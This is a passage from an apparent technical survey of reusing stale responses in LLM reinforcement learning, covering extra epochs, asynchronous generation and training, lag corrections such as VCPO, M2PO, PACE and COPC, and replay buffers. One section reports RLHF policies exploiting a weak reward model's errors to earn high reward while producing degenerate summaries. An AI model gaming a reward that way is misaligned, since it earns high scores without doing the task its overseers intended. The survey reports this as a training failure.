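Suppose a group has four correct and four incorrect responses, and one update makes the tokens of the correct ones 1% more likely on average and those of the incorrect ones 1% less likely. The estimated success rate rises from 50% to 66%. Again before dividing by the standard deviation, a correct response's advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.34 and an incorrect response's falls from −0.5 to −0.66. The method then multiplies each advantage by the response's weight relative to the average, which gives +0.45 and −0.45. The weighted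 advantages still sum to zero, and their effect on the policy is about 10% weaker than on the first update. This effect continues to weaken as the policy increasingly favours the correct responses.

The method also removes a group from the remaining updates if its log-probabilities drift too far, its effective sample size falls below half the group size, or its estimated success rate stays close to 0% or 100%. In the experiment, all 20 batches still completed four updates, and 48% of the response uses had a nonzero weight, compared with 51% in the run without reuse. The groups therefore still provided a training signal through all four passes.

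The reuse run also had no PPO clipping and a different objective, and no third run made four ordinary GRPO passes over each batch. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reuse from the effects of these other changes. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* also doesn't report how long the two runs took.

### Increasing the lag without repeating responses

Extra epochs both repeat responses and increase the lag, so either could cause a loss of accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, varied the lag alone. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and made 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch. The minibatch size stayed at 256 and the batch grew in proportion to the number of updates, which implies a single pass over each batch. Every run made 1,600 updates, so all trained on the same number of responses.

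The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Li and colleagues also tested each method with their own correction, selective importance sampling (SIS).

| Updates per batch | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO | GRPO with SIS | DAPO with SIS | GSPO with SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 55.1 | 53.5 |
| 8 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 52.2 |
| 16 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 50.2 |

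Accuracy was lower with 16 updates than with 4 in every column, by 0.5 points for GRPO, 2.4 for DAPO and 3.4 for GSPO. GRPO and DAPO lost no accuracy going from 4 updates to 8. A large part of the decline came from one benchmark, AMC 2023. DAPO's score there fell by eight points, which explains about two of the 2.4 points it lost on average.

These losses are modest for such a large increase in lag, which suggests that four or eight minibatches are fairly safe for responses of up to 3,072 tokens, the limit in this experiment.

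SIS raised accuracy in every row, but it didn't make the methods more tolerant of lag. With SIS, going from 4 updates to 16 lowered accuracy by 0.7, 2.2 and 3.4 points, almost the same as without it.

The method accepts each token with a probability equal to the token's ratio divided by the largest ratio among the likely next tokens. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio as their weight. Li and colleagues argue that this adds no bias because the accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution.

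That is true only of the accepted tokens, and the update also includes the rejected ones. In the earlier two-response example, training moved the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. The better response has the larger ratio, so it is always accepted and its weight falls from 1.6 to 1. The worse response is accepted a quarter of the time, which raises its average weight from 0.4 to 0.55. The estimated mean reward is then 0.5, although the true value is 0.8. SIS pulls the weights towards 1, as other methods for limiting extreme ratios do, and this may be why it helps at every lag.

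### Reuse in distillation

Wang and colleagues' distillation experiments are the only ones here that report time as well as accuracy. Their objective differs from RLHF's because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, without a reward for the whole response, human preferences or a check of the answer.

One student was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which learned from a version of itself trained further with reinforcement learning. The other was Qwen3-4B, which learned from a separate 30-billion-parameter model. The score is an average over mathematics, science questions and two programming benchmarks. "Partial reuse" means one update on the full batch and three more on a random quarter of its tokens.

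| Student and method | Batches | Updates | Minutes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, no reuse | 67 | 67 | 590.5 | 38.45 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, no reuse | 20 | 20 | 178.8 | 38.02 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, partial reuse | 17 | 68 | 205.1 | 38.63 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, four full passes | 17 | 68 | 226.0 | 38.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, no reuse | 15 | 15 | 148.7 | 51.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, partial reuse | 15 | 60 | 142.4 | 50.37 |
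| Qwen3-4B, four full passes | 15 | 60 | 190.2 | 48.46 |

For the DeepSeek student, four passes over 17 batches scored slightly higher than training on 67 fresh batches and took 38% of the time. But a run that stopped after 20 fresh batches (second row) was even faster and scored only 0.9 points below the best run, which makes the result less impressive. When most of the learning happens in the first 20 updates, almost any method that reduces generation looks good, so such comparisons need a short run without reuse as well as the long one.

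For Qwen3-4B, four passes lowered the average by 3.4 points and took 28% longer. About three-quarters of that loss came from the programming benchmark HumanEval+, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.4%. The runs used the same number of batches, so more passes meant more updates, and no run made 60 updates on fresh responses. The loss may have come from too many updates of any kind rather than from old responses.

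Partial reuse did less damage than full passes. It put less than half as many tokens through training, which fits either explanation.

### Choosing a setting for RLHF

The experiments above come from mathematics, solver programs and distillation. In RLHF, extra updates can also exploit errors in the reward model. Huang and colleagues show what this can look like in summarisation, where they trained models of three sizes with the same four inner epochs. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted far from the starting policy and earned a higher reward even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran dozens of words together without spaces.

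The smallest reward model was the least reliable, agreeing with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 77% for the largest. Huang and colleagues did not vary the number of inner epochs, so they can't tell whether fewer epochs would have prevented the failure.

The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so four passes are statistically much safer than they would be for long responses. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, the effective fraction for whole-response weights is 95% at 53 tokens and 37% at 1,000. Reuse saves the most time on long responses, but these also have the largest mismatch.

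Comparing PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives less direct evidence of how much fresh responses help in preference training. DPO trains on existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses without generating new ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets, using 13-billion-parameter models. PPO did better on all five, by an average of 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. PPO also uses a separate reward model, so fresh responses may explain only part of that small gap.

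For an RLHF run, this evidence supports starting with one pass over each batch, split into a few minibatches. A single update per batch does not guarantee stability, since GRPO collapsed under that setting on Countdown. A second pass is worth testing when generation takes most of the time, but the evidence for four passes is limited to a few runs with verifiable rewards or a teacher. The learning rate matters in any such test because AdamW rescales gradients, so doubling the updates at the same learning rate lets each batch move the policy up to twice as far. If accuracy then falls, the larger movement may be the cause.

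### Repeating prompts

Papers sometimes use "data reuse" for the much milder practice of returning to the same prompts with new responses, which adds no lag.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested how many times a model can train on the same problems before it overfits. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They kept the total amount of training fixed and replaced the full set of problems with smaller subsets of the same difficulty, so the model saw each problem more often. Accuracy on unseen problems did not fall significantly with up to 25 passes over the subset, but the model showed clear signs of overfitting with 100.

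Distillation seems to tolerate even more repetition. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen3-4B student generated 3,840 responses to a single mathematics prompt and reached 44.7% on their mathematics benchmarks. With one response to each of 3,840 different prompts, it reached 46.8%. Repeated prompts may be more informative when a teacher gives feedback on every token than when the only feedback is a reward of 0 or 1. But with so few prompts, the choice of prompt matters a great deal. In programming, the student scored 53.3 before training and between 50.0 and 61.4 after single-prompt runs.

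InstructGPT used about eight passes per prompt and the summarisation replication used 8.6, both well below 25. The replication generated a new response on each pass and trained on it for four inner epochs, so a typical prompt took part in about 34 updates.

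## Generating and training at the same time

Taking more updates from each batch reduces the generation time per update. Asynchronous training also saves time, by running generation and training at the same time on different GPUs. If a batch takes 60 seconds to generate and 40 seconds to train on, alternating between them takes 100 seconds per batch and leaves each set of GPUs idle for part of that time. Running both at once takes about 60 seconds per batch.

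Responses lag behind the model being trained because, while the trainer works on one batch, the generators write the next with weights that the trainer is about to replace. In the simplest arrangement, every response is one batch old when the trainer reaches it. Systems in which the generators and trainer never pause to synchronize can fall much further behind, but they never have to wait for the slowest response in a batch. Lambert adds that longer gaps between weight transfers would make it easier to spread a run over several data centres.

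### Why a long response has no single behaviour policy

Many asynchronous systems send new weights to the generators in the middle of a response. For example, a generator might start a 3,000-token response with version 10 of the weights, then switch to version 11 after 1,000 tokens and version 12 after 2,000, without restarting. The finished response waits in a queue until the trainer has reached version 15.

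| Tokens | Version that wrote them | Lag when the response is complete | Lag when the trainer uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | | 1 | 4 |

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that, of the average lag of four updates, one built up during generation and three while the response waited.

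The probability of this response is the product of version 10's probability for the first third, version 11's for the second and version 12's for the last, which no single version would have assigned to the whole response. The importance ratio is still easy to compute from the log-probabilities that the generator stored. Recomputing the old probabilities with the training software is harder, since it would take all three sets of weights and a record of which tokens each one generated. If the run recomputes them with one recent version instead, the ratio that should measure only the difference between the generation and training software also includes the effect of lag between model versions.

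Group baselines have a similar problem. Eight responses to one prompt may come from different versions of the policy, in which case their mean reward is an average across those versions.

### How much lag RLHF tolerates

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the main study of lag with reward models, *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. They used the gold model to label data for a smaller reward model, trained the policy with the smaller model, and then used the gold model to compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones. A policy that only exploited the smaller model's errors would do badly in that comparison.

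Each run consisted of 256 updates on 512 samples each. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the lag by generating N minibatches at a time and making one update from each, so the lag ran from 0 to N − 1 updates. PPO had the highest win rate when N was 1 and was nearly as good when N was 2, but it got worse as N rose towards 64. Training with N at 64 is close to offline, because the 256 updates use only four rounds of generation.

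All the runs lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from PPO's starting point, but those with more lag moved along it more slowly. This is mildly reassuring for RLHF because it suggests that lag slowed PPO without making it exploit the reward model more at a given KL divergence.

*Online DPO* tolerated lag best. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and the loss raises its log-probability relative to the other's, with both measured against the reference policy. At N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount, though PPO was better at N = 1. Fine-tuning on the better of two responses did not tolerate lag well, so the robustness probably comes from contrasting the responses rather than from having two of them. The DPO loss also never uses the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it has no importance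 ratio that can become extreme.

Larger policies lost less performance as N increased. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even training with N = 64 ended close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not have this benefit.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran generation and training at the same time, training on responses that were one step old. With either synchronous or asynchronous training, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o. On GSM8K, where the reward was an exact match with the right answer, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% with synchronous training and 52.6% with asynchronous. The paper describes the chatbot run as 38% faster and the mathematics run as 68% faster, but the first figure is time saved and the second is an increase in speed. Measured as time saved, the figures are 38% and 41%, so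 these results give little reason to think asynchronous training suits reasoning better than RLHF.

Both runs used online DPO, so they don't show that asynchronous PPO would match synchronous PPO. The synchronous chatbot run used one GPU for generation and seven for training, and each group was idle while the other worked. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably beat their setup.

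They also tested making several updates on each minibatch when generation was the bottleneck. This raised the win rate for a given number of responses with the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models. At every size, though, the extra updates left the policy further from its starting point by the time it reached a given win rate, an increase in drift that lag alone did not cause.

Other work on preference training suggests that moderate reuse is safe. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that stale samples hurt PPO, while eight gradient steps per batch of fresh samples did about as well as one. In *Humanline* (2025), online DPO for instruction following worked best with new responses every 32 steps. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses an objective designed for off-policy data and reports preference training about five times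 as fast as Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous DPO.

### Effective sample size falls before reward does

Reasoning runs usually have longer responses and no KL penalty, and lag can make them collapse. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. They weighted whole responses and capped the weights at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest in their tests. The effective sample size still declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the generating and current policies shot up, and reward and test accuracy fell sharply.

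Their method, VCPO (variance-controlled policy optimisation), makes two changes. The first lowers the learning rate η when a few responses dominate the batch:

$$\eta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\mathrm{off}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{on}}}},$$

where ρ_off is the batch's effective sample size as a fraction of its actual size and ρ_on is the same fraction in an on-policy step. The second fraction can be below 1 because the generation and training software disagree slightly. If ρ_on is 0.9 and ρ_off falls to 0.225, the learning rate halves. The square root comes from a common rule for Adam-type optimisers, which raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. VCPO computes the effective sample size before capping the weights, so the cap can't hide the problem.

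The second change is a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. For responses with weights w_i, rewards R_i and log-probability gradients g_i, it is

$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

For example, suppose two responses have equally large gradients, one with a weight of 2 and a reward of 1, the other with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 0. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5, which gives weighted advantages of +1 and −0.25. The new baseline is 0.94, which gives +0.12 and −0.47. When one response dominates the batch, the baseline moves close to that response's reward, and its advantage falls close to zero. Including each response's reward in its own baseline adds some bias, but the new baseline limits the damage from an extreme weight.

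Computing the baseline requires the size of every response's gradient. Huang and colleagues accumulate two gradient sums in a single backward pass, which increases the time per step by 19% and memory use by 14%.

| Task | Lag limit | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
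| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The best-known result comes from the last row, where responses were at most two updates old. Training took about 42 hours with VCPO and 105 hours synchronously, a 2.5-fold speedup. Part of that saving came from stopping earlier, since VCPO passed the synchronous run's best accuracy after 220 steps, while the synchronous time covers 300. Per step, asynchronous training was about 1.8 times as fast. At a lag of 10, the speedups were 1.6 and 1.4.

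VCPO remained stable at a lag of 128, but training got no faster beyond a lag of 10, so there is little reason to use a longer one. The experiments used only verifiable rewards and dense models. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports more mixed results for a different method based on effective sample size. On GSM8K, with responses up to ten versions old, GRPO was ahead in the middle of training, but the new method was ahead at the end.

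### Lag and learning rate together

How far apart two policies are depends on both the number of updates between them and the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using plain GRPO with no extra correction for lag. The generators received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table gives the number of updates before reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

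| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the interval S and the learning rate η. Runs were stable when Sη was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. AdamW keeps the size of a step roughly proportional to the learning rate, so Sη measures how far the current policy can move before the generators receive its new weights. Anyone who doubles the interval should therefore halve the learning rate.

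Whatever the interval, the runs that collapsed always did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Song and colleagues attribute this to the weights drifting steadily in one direction, at a speed set by the learning rate. In their account, the run fails after the weights have moved a certain distance.

A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and a long period of rising reward is poor evidence of stability. With new weights every 32 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but was still stable after about 1,400 updates at 8 × 10⁻⁸.

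The exact agreement in the table is partly due to coarse measurement. Song and colleagues date each collapse by the first copied set of weights that shows a sharp drop in reward. When weights are copied every 32 updates, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have happened at any point up to then. Most settings were also run with only one random seed.

The constants depend on the setup. Qwen3-8B lasted twice as many updates as the Llama models at the same learning rates, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with new weights every 16 updates, it collapsed after 64 updates. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B at the same learning rate for 400 steps with lags of up to 8, and report slower early learning but no collapse. The rule for trading the interval against the learning rate is more useful than the thresholds, which have to be measured for each run.

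### Learning from responses 256 updates old

A stale response may not help training, either because it contains little useful information or because the algorithm discards that information. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) separated these two explanations in *Prosperity Before Collapse*. They stored responses to mathematics problems with verifiable rewards for a fixed number of updates, then trained on each response once. With responses at least 256 updates old, GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than with fresh ones. Without clipping, GRPO did much better on the stale responses for a while, sometimes matching training on fresh ones, and then collapsed.

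The responses were evidently still informative, but clipping had discarded much of that information. The tokens whose ratios had changed most were mostly those where the model had been uncertain between several continuations, and the choice of token at those points has the most effect on what follows.

M2PO, their method, replaces the limit on each token with a limit on the average. It considers only tokens whose probability has already moved in the direction the advantage favours, and computes

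$$\hat M_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\log r_i)^2.$$

If the average squared log ratio exceeds 0.04, M2PO masks the token with the most extreme ratio and recomputes the average, repeating until it is low enough. An average of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log ratio of ±0.2, or ratios of about 0.82 and 1.22, which is close to PPO's usual range. Unlike PPO, M2PO lets one token go well outside this range if the others stay near 1. For example, if 100 tokens had a ratio of 1, M2PO would keep an additional token with a ratio of 3 but mask one with a ratio of 10. In training on stale data, M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for GRPO's clipping.

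Zheng and colleagues report that training at this lag gave accuracy comparable to training on fresh responses, for six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* also recovered fast early learning from stale responses, by widening the clipping range to between 0 and 5. Training later collapsed, which the paper traced to tokens with low ratios and negative advantages. PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8 would have stopped updates from lowering these tokens' probabilities further, but a lower limit of 0 never does.

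M2PO does less well in a system with real queues. In Li and colleagues' experiments it beat uncorrected asynchronous training but trailed synchronous training by 2.3 points on ordinary mathematics and 6.0 points with tools. One possible reason is that Zheng and colleagues kept the lag almost constant, while a real system mixes responses of different ages and may change the weights partway through a response.

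### Where responses wait

Lag that builds up in a queue is the easiest kind to avoid. If four batches are waiting and the trainer uses one per update, each new response waits about four updates. The backlog doesn't speed up a trainer that is already busy. When Li and colleagues tracked an asynchronous run whose generators outpaced its trainer, the lag from waiting grew while the lag from generation stayed fairly steady.

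PACE (pool-aware control of effective staleness) discards surplus responses when the queue exceeds a target size. Discarding the oldest first would remove many long responses, which often come from harder problems. PACE therefore counts waiting lag in full but multiplies generation lag by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is small when the updated weights give the part of the response already written about the same probability as before.

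The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, from each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 steps.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, ordinary solutions | Qwen3-4B, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| M2PO | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| PACE, counting all lag equally | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

In a timing test on six GPUs, a step took 97.0 seconds with synchronous training, 26.2 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28.2 with PACE. On ordinary solutions, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

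PACE throws away some of the responses it generates, so it lowers sample utilisation by design. A persistent surplus of responses means that generation has too many GPUs, and moving some to training would shorten the queue without wasting responses. Filtering makes more sense for surpluses that come and go.

### Advantages go stale too

Even with an exact importance ratio, a token's advantage depends on the text after it, which the old policy wrote. Suppose the old policy often made an arithmetic mistake late in its solutions and the current policy rarely does. A good opening step followed by that mistake still gets a low advantage.

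Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, correct both quantities. Their method (coupled off-policy correction) relies on a critic. The change in the critic's prediction at token j, after adding any reward received there, is

$$\delta_j=r_j+V_{j+1}-V_j.$$

With the settings they use, an ordinary PPO advantage is the sum of these changes from token t to the end. COPC multiplies each later change by that token's importance ratio, clipped to a range around 1:

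$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j.$$

In this formula r_j is a reward, and ρ̄_j is the clipped ratio. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the good step and 0.6 after it. The slip lowers the prediction to 0.2, and the answer turns out to be wrong, for a reward of 0. The changes are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, which add up to an ordinary advantage of −0.5 for the good step. If the current policy is half as likely to make the slip, multiplying the slip's change by the exact ratio of 0.5 raises the advantage to −0.3. If the ratio is clipped so that it can't go below 0.8, the advantage is −0.42.

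COPC avoids the product of many ratios that makes whole-response weights noisy. If the critic predicted the current policy's reward perfectly, the weighted changes would average zero at every later position, whatever text the old policy had generated up to that point. A real critic makes errors, which are still weighted by how often the old policy reached each position, so the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the critic.

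The two corrections also interact, because the gradient multiplies the weight by the advantage. Errors in one can increase or cancel errors in the other, and a large weight amplifies the noise in an advantage. COPC masks tokens with extreme ratios, as SAO does. At lags of 8, 12 and 16, loosening the correction to the advantages improved accuracy when this mask was strict and reduced it when the mask was loose.

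On mathematics with tools, COPC averaged 50.3% across five benchmarks, compared with 48.1% without the correction to the advantages and 48.3% for the best competing method. On question answering with a search engine, it averaged 44.6%, compared with 40.8% without the correction and 41.8% for the best competitor. Most of the competing methods collapsed late in the search runs, while COPC stayed stable. On mathematics, each COPC step took 239 seconds, compared with 237 for asynchronous PPO and 411 for synchronous PPO. Hu and colleagues compare COPC's accuracy only with that of other asynchronous methods, so their tables don't show how much the lag still lowers accuracy.

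PPO-based RLHF already has a critic and could use the same correction, although the stored KL penalties would still be out of date.

### Overlapping the stages without lag

A run can also overlap generation and training while keeping every response on-policy. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) copies the current weights to the generators, which then write one full batch. As each response arrives, the trainer computes its gradient and adds it to a running total. The trainer updates the weights only after it has processed the whole batch. Every response in the batch therefore comes from the same policy, and the order of arrival doesn't matter because the gradients are summed.

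Writing G for generation time and T for training time, the greatest possible speedup over taking turns is

$$\frac{G+T}{\max(G,T)}\le 2.$$

Generating and training at the same time can at most double throughput, which happens when the two stages take equally long. If generation takes 85% of the time, the maximum speedup is 1.18 times, unless the run moves GPUs from training to generation. Training with a lag of one batch has the same limit, because its steps also take as long as the slower stage. Lu and Luo measured about twice the throughput of their own synchronous system on Ascend processors, with comparable accuracy. Their larger gains, such as 3.09 times the throughput of verl, include the effects of other optimisations.

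This approach makes only one update per batch, so it loses the extra updates that minibatches provide. The trainer also has to wait for the slowest response. If response times were as uneven as in the *EfficientRollout* measurements, it would spend most of the iteration waiting for the last 1% of responses.

The update is also not quite as standard as Lu and Luo claim. In their algorithm, the current weights generate the responses, but the old probabilities in GRPO's ratio come from the previous iteration's weights. The correct ratio would be 1, so the one they compute reweights and clips tokens that need no correction. Taking the old probabilities from the current weights would fix this, though the difference between generation and training software would remain.

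For RLHF with short responses of similar length, overlap within an iteration is a sensible first choice. Few responses hold up the batch, so allowing lag would save little more time. Lag becomes more attractive when response lengths vary widely or the policy has to wait for tools.

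## Storing and replaying older responses

Replay keeps responses after their iteration ends and mixes them into later batches. A batch of 512 might contain 256 new responses and 256 from the last few iterations, so the run generates half as much text per batch. Because replay can draw on many batches, it repeats any one batch's sampling noise less often than extra passes over the newest batch do. However, the lag between the policy that generated a response and the policy being trained is longer, and one batch can contain responses from several policies.

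*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) treats the design of a replay buffer as a trade-off between noise from stale responses, sample diversity and the compute needed for generation. It finds that strictly on-policy sampling is suboptimal when generation takes a lot of compute. The language-model experiments below took their rewards from automatic answer checks or game scores, not human preferences.

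### What to store and what to recompute

For each response, the buffer needs the prompt, the tokens, each token's log-probability at generation, the reward and the update number of the policy that generated it. At 8 bytes per token, 50,000 responses of 1,000 tokens need about 400 megabytes, so storage is rarely a constraint. It is harder to determine which stored values are still correct.

| Quantity | On replay |
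|---|---|
| Log-probabilities at generation | Keep |
| Reference policy's log-probabilities | Keep, because that model is frozen |
| Reward model's score | Keep while the reward model is unchanged |
| Current policy's log-probabilities | Recompute at every update |
| KL penalty | Recompute from the current and reference log-probabilities |
| Advantage | Recompute if possible |

A run with a critic can recompute advantages by passing the stored responses through the current critic, as most earlier versions of PPO with replay did. Group baselines are harder to update. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that refreshing a group's advantages would require generating the whole group again. The weighted success rate in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* is one way to approximate the new values without generating new responses.

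### Weighting responses from several policies

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of responses from K policies, μ_1 to μ_K. The simplest choice is to weight each response by the usual importance ratio between the current policy π and the policy that wrote it. The *balance heuristic*, which *REX-RAG* (2025) credits to Veach and Guibas (1995), divides by the average probability under all K policies instead:

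$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(y)}.$$

This is still an exact importance weight. Pooling the K sets of responses is like sampling from the average of the K policies, so the usual importance sampling identity holds with that average as the behaviour policy.

If the current policy is one of the K, the weight can't exceed K, because the denominator includes π(y)/K and its other terms can't be negative. More generally, if a fraction c of the batch comes from the current policy, no weight exceeds 1/c. *Variance Reduction based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2022) guarantees this bound by including such samples in every batch.

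In the earlier example, the old policy used an approach once in 1,000 responses and the current policy uses it once in ten. If the denominator is the old policy's probability alone, an old response with this approach gets a weight of 0.1/0.001, or 100. If half the batch is fresh, the balance heuristic gives it a weight of 0.1/0.0505, or about 1.98. Fresh responses with the same approach also get about 1.98 instead of 1. About one in ten fresh responses uses the approach, so the estimate no longer depends on a rare old response with a huge weight.

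The bound is exact only at the first update, because later updates move the current policy away from the one that generated the fresh responses. Computing the mixture weight also requires every policy's probability for every response, so a run has to keep old copies of the model and use them to score responses that other policies generated. Each copy takes about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit precision. Language-model researchers have used mixture weights mainly for other purposes. For example, *RL-PLUS* (2025) uses them for responses from an external policy.

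### Replay in PPO for simulated robots

Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, isolated the effect of replay by adding it to PPO and changing as little else as possible. Their tasks were simulated robot control, such as making a one-legged robot hop, and involved no language model. They trained the policy on data from the last two, four or eight iterations, using the advantages the critic had first computed. They trained the critic only on new data.

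In the first comparison, the minibatch size stayed fixed, so a window of four iterations meant four times as many updates per iteration. The table gives the average final return over ten runs. "Own" computes each action's importance weight using the policy that took it, and "balance" uses the balance heuristic.

| Task | PPO | PPO, four times the epochs | Own, window of 4 | Balance, window of 4 | Own, window of 8 | Balance, window of 8 |
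|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.35 | −6.76 | −4.25 | −3.99 | −4.15 | −3.94 |
| Walker2d | 2,430 | 682 | 3,740 | 3,230 | 3,650 | 2,660 |
| Hopper | 2,530 | 1,190 | 3,220 | 3,110 | 2,130 | 2,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,330 | 4,840 | 5,960 | 6,170 | 5,870 | 5,720 |

A window of four batches beat ordinary PPO on every task. Making the same number of updates on the newest batch alone did much worse on three of the four tasks, so the gain came from the additional data rather than the additional updates.

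On Hopper, a window of eight did worse than no replay. The run made 2,560 updates per iteration instead of 320, and each minibatch of 64 contained only eight new samples. When Montenegro and colleagues enlarged the minibatches and kept the number of updates the same as PPO's, a window of eight scored 2,750 with own-policy weights and 2,910 with the balance heuristic, both above PPO's 2,530. The old data alone therefore does not explain why the long window was harmful. Even in this comparison, a window of eight generally scored little or no higher than a window of four.

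Replay usually improved the final policy, but it sped up learning consistently only on two robot tasks, Reacher and Ant. Neither weighting method was better overall. PPO clipped more of the oldest data with own-policy weights than with the balance heuristic, but the balance heuristic could cause new data to be clipped before the first update.

### How much replay can help

Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, analyse how strongly replayed responses should influence an update. Let a be the replayed responses' share of the gradient, v_F and v_R the variances of the fresh and replayed gradient estimates, and Δ the bias of the replayed one. If the two estimates have independent errors and the fresh one is unbiased, the expected squared error is at most

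$$(1-a)^2v_F+a^2\left(v_R+\Delta^2\right).$$

A small enough positive value of *a* always reduces this error, because the first term falls in proportion to *a* while the second grows only with its square. Replaying a small share of old responses therefore gives a lower error than replaying none, even when those responses are badly biased.

Replay compares less favourably with generating a full batch than with discarding the old responses. By default, ReFlow lets replayed responses fill up to half the batch and halves their weight, so a is one third when they fill half. If a full fresh batch has a variance of 1, each half has a variance of 2, and the error is 1.11 + Δ²/9. Replay at these settings therefore halves the generation but makes the gradient's error at least 11% higher than with a full fresh batch, which is worthwhile when generation takes most of the compute and Δ is small.

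Tian and colleagues report that ReFlow achieves up to 2.06 times the throughput of other systems on mathematics and coding tasks, with similar training reward. Their measure counts every token the trainer processes, including replayed ones. The curves of reward against time are better evidence, and show an 8-billion-parameter model reaching similar reward substantially earlier. They don't isolate the contribution of replay, because ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training as demand changes.

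### Choosing which responses to replay

Simple replay often performs worse than no replay. When Tian and colleagues reused a fixed fraction of the previous step's responses, learning slowed and the final score fell. Yoo and colleagues found that drawing each batch at random from a pool of new and old responses lowered Qwen3-4B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.8 to 26.9.

Yoo and colleagues' method keeps every fresh response that provides a training signal, adds half as many old ones, and discards responses more than ten steps old. It favours old responses with large advantages, such as the one correct answer in a group of failures. The method raised the average score to 29.4, although the standard deviation across seeds was 2.3. With 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models, the gain was about 0.6 points. They acknowledge that replay biases their gradient and that they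 do not correct for it.

FreshPER, the method that Ma and colleagues derive from their bound on effective sample size, has no fixed age limit. It gives each stored response a priority that decays with its age Δ in updates:

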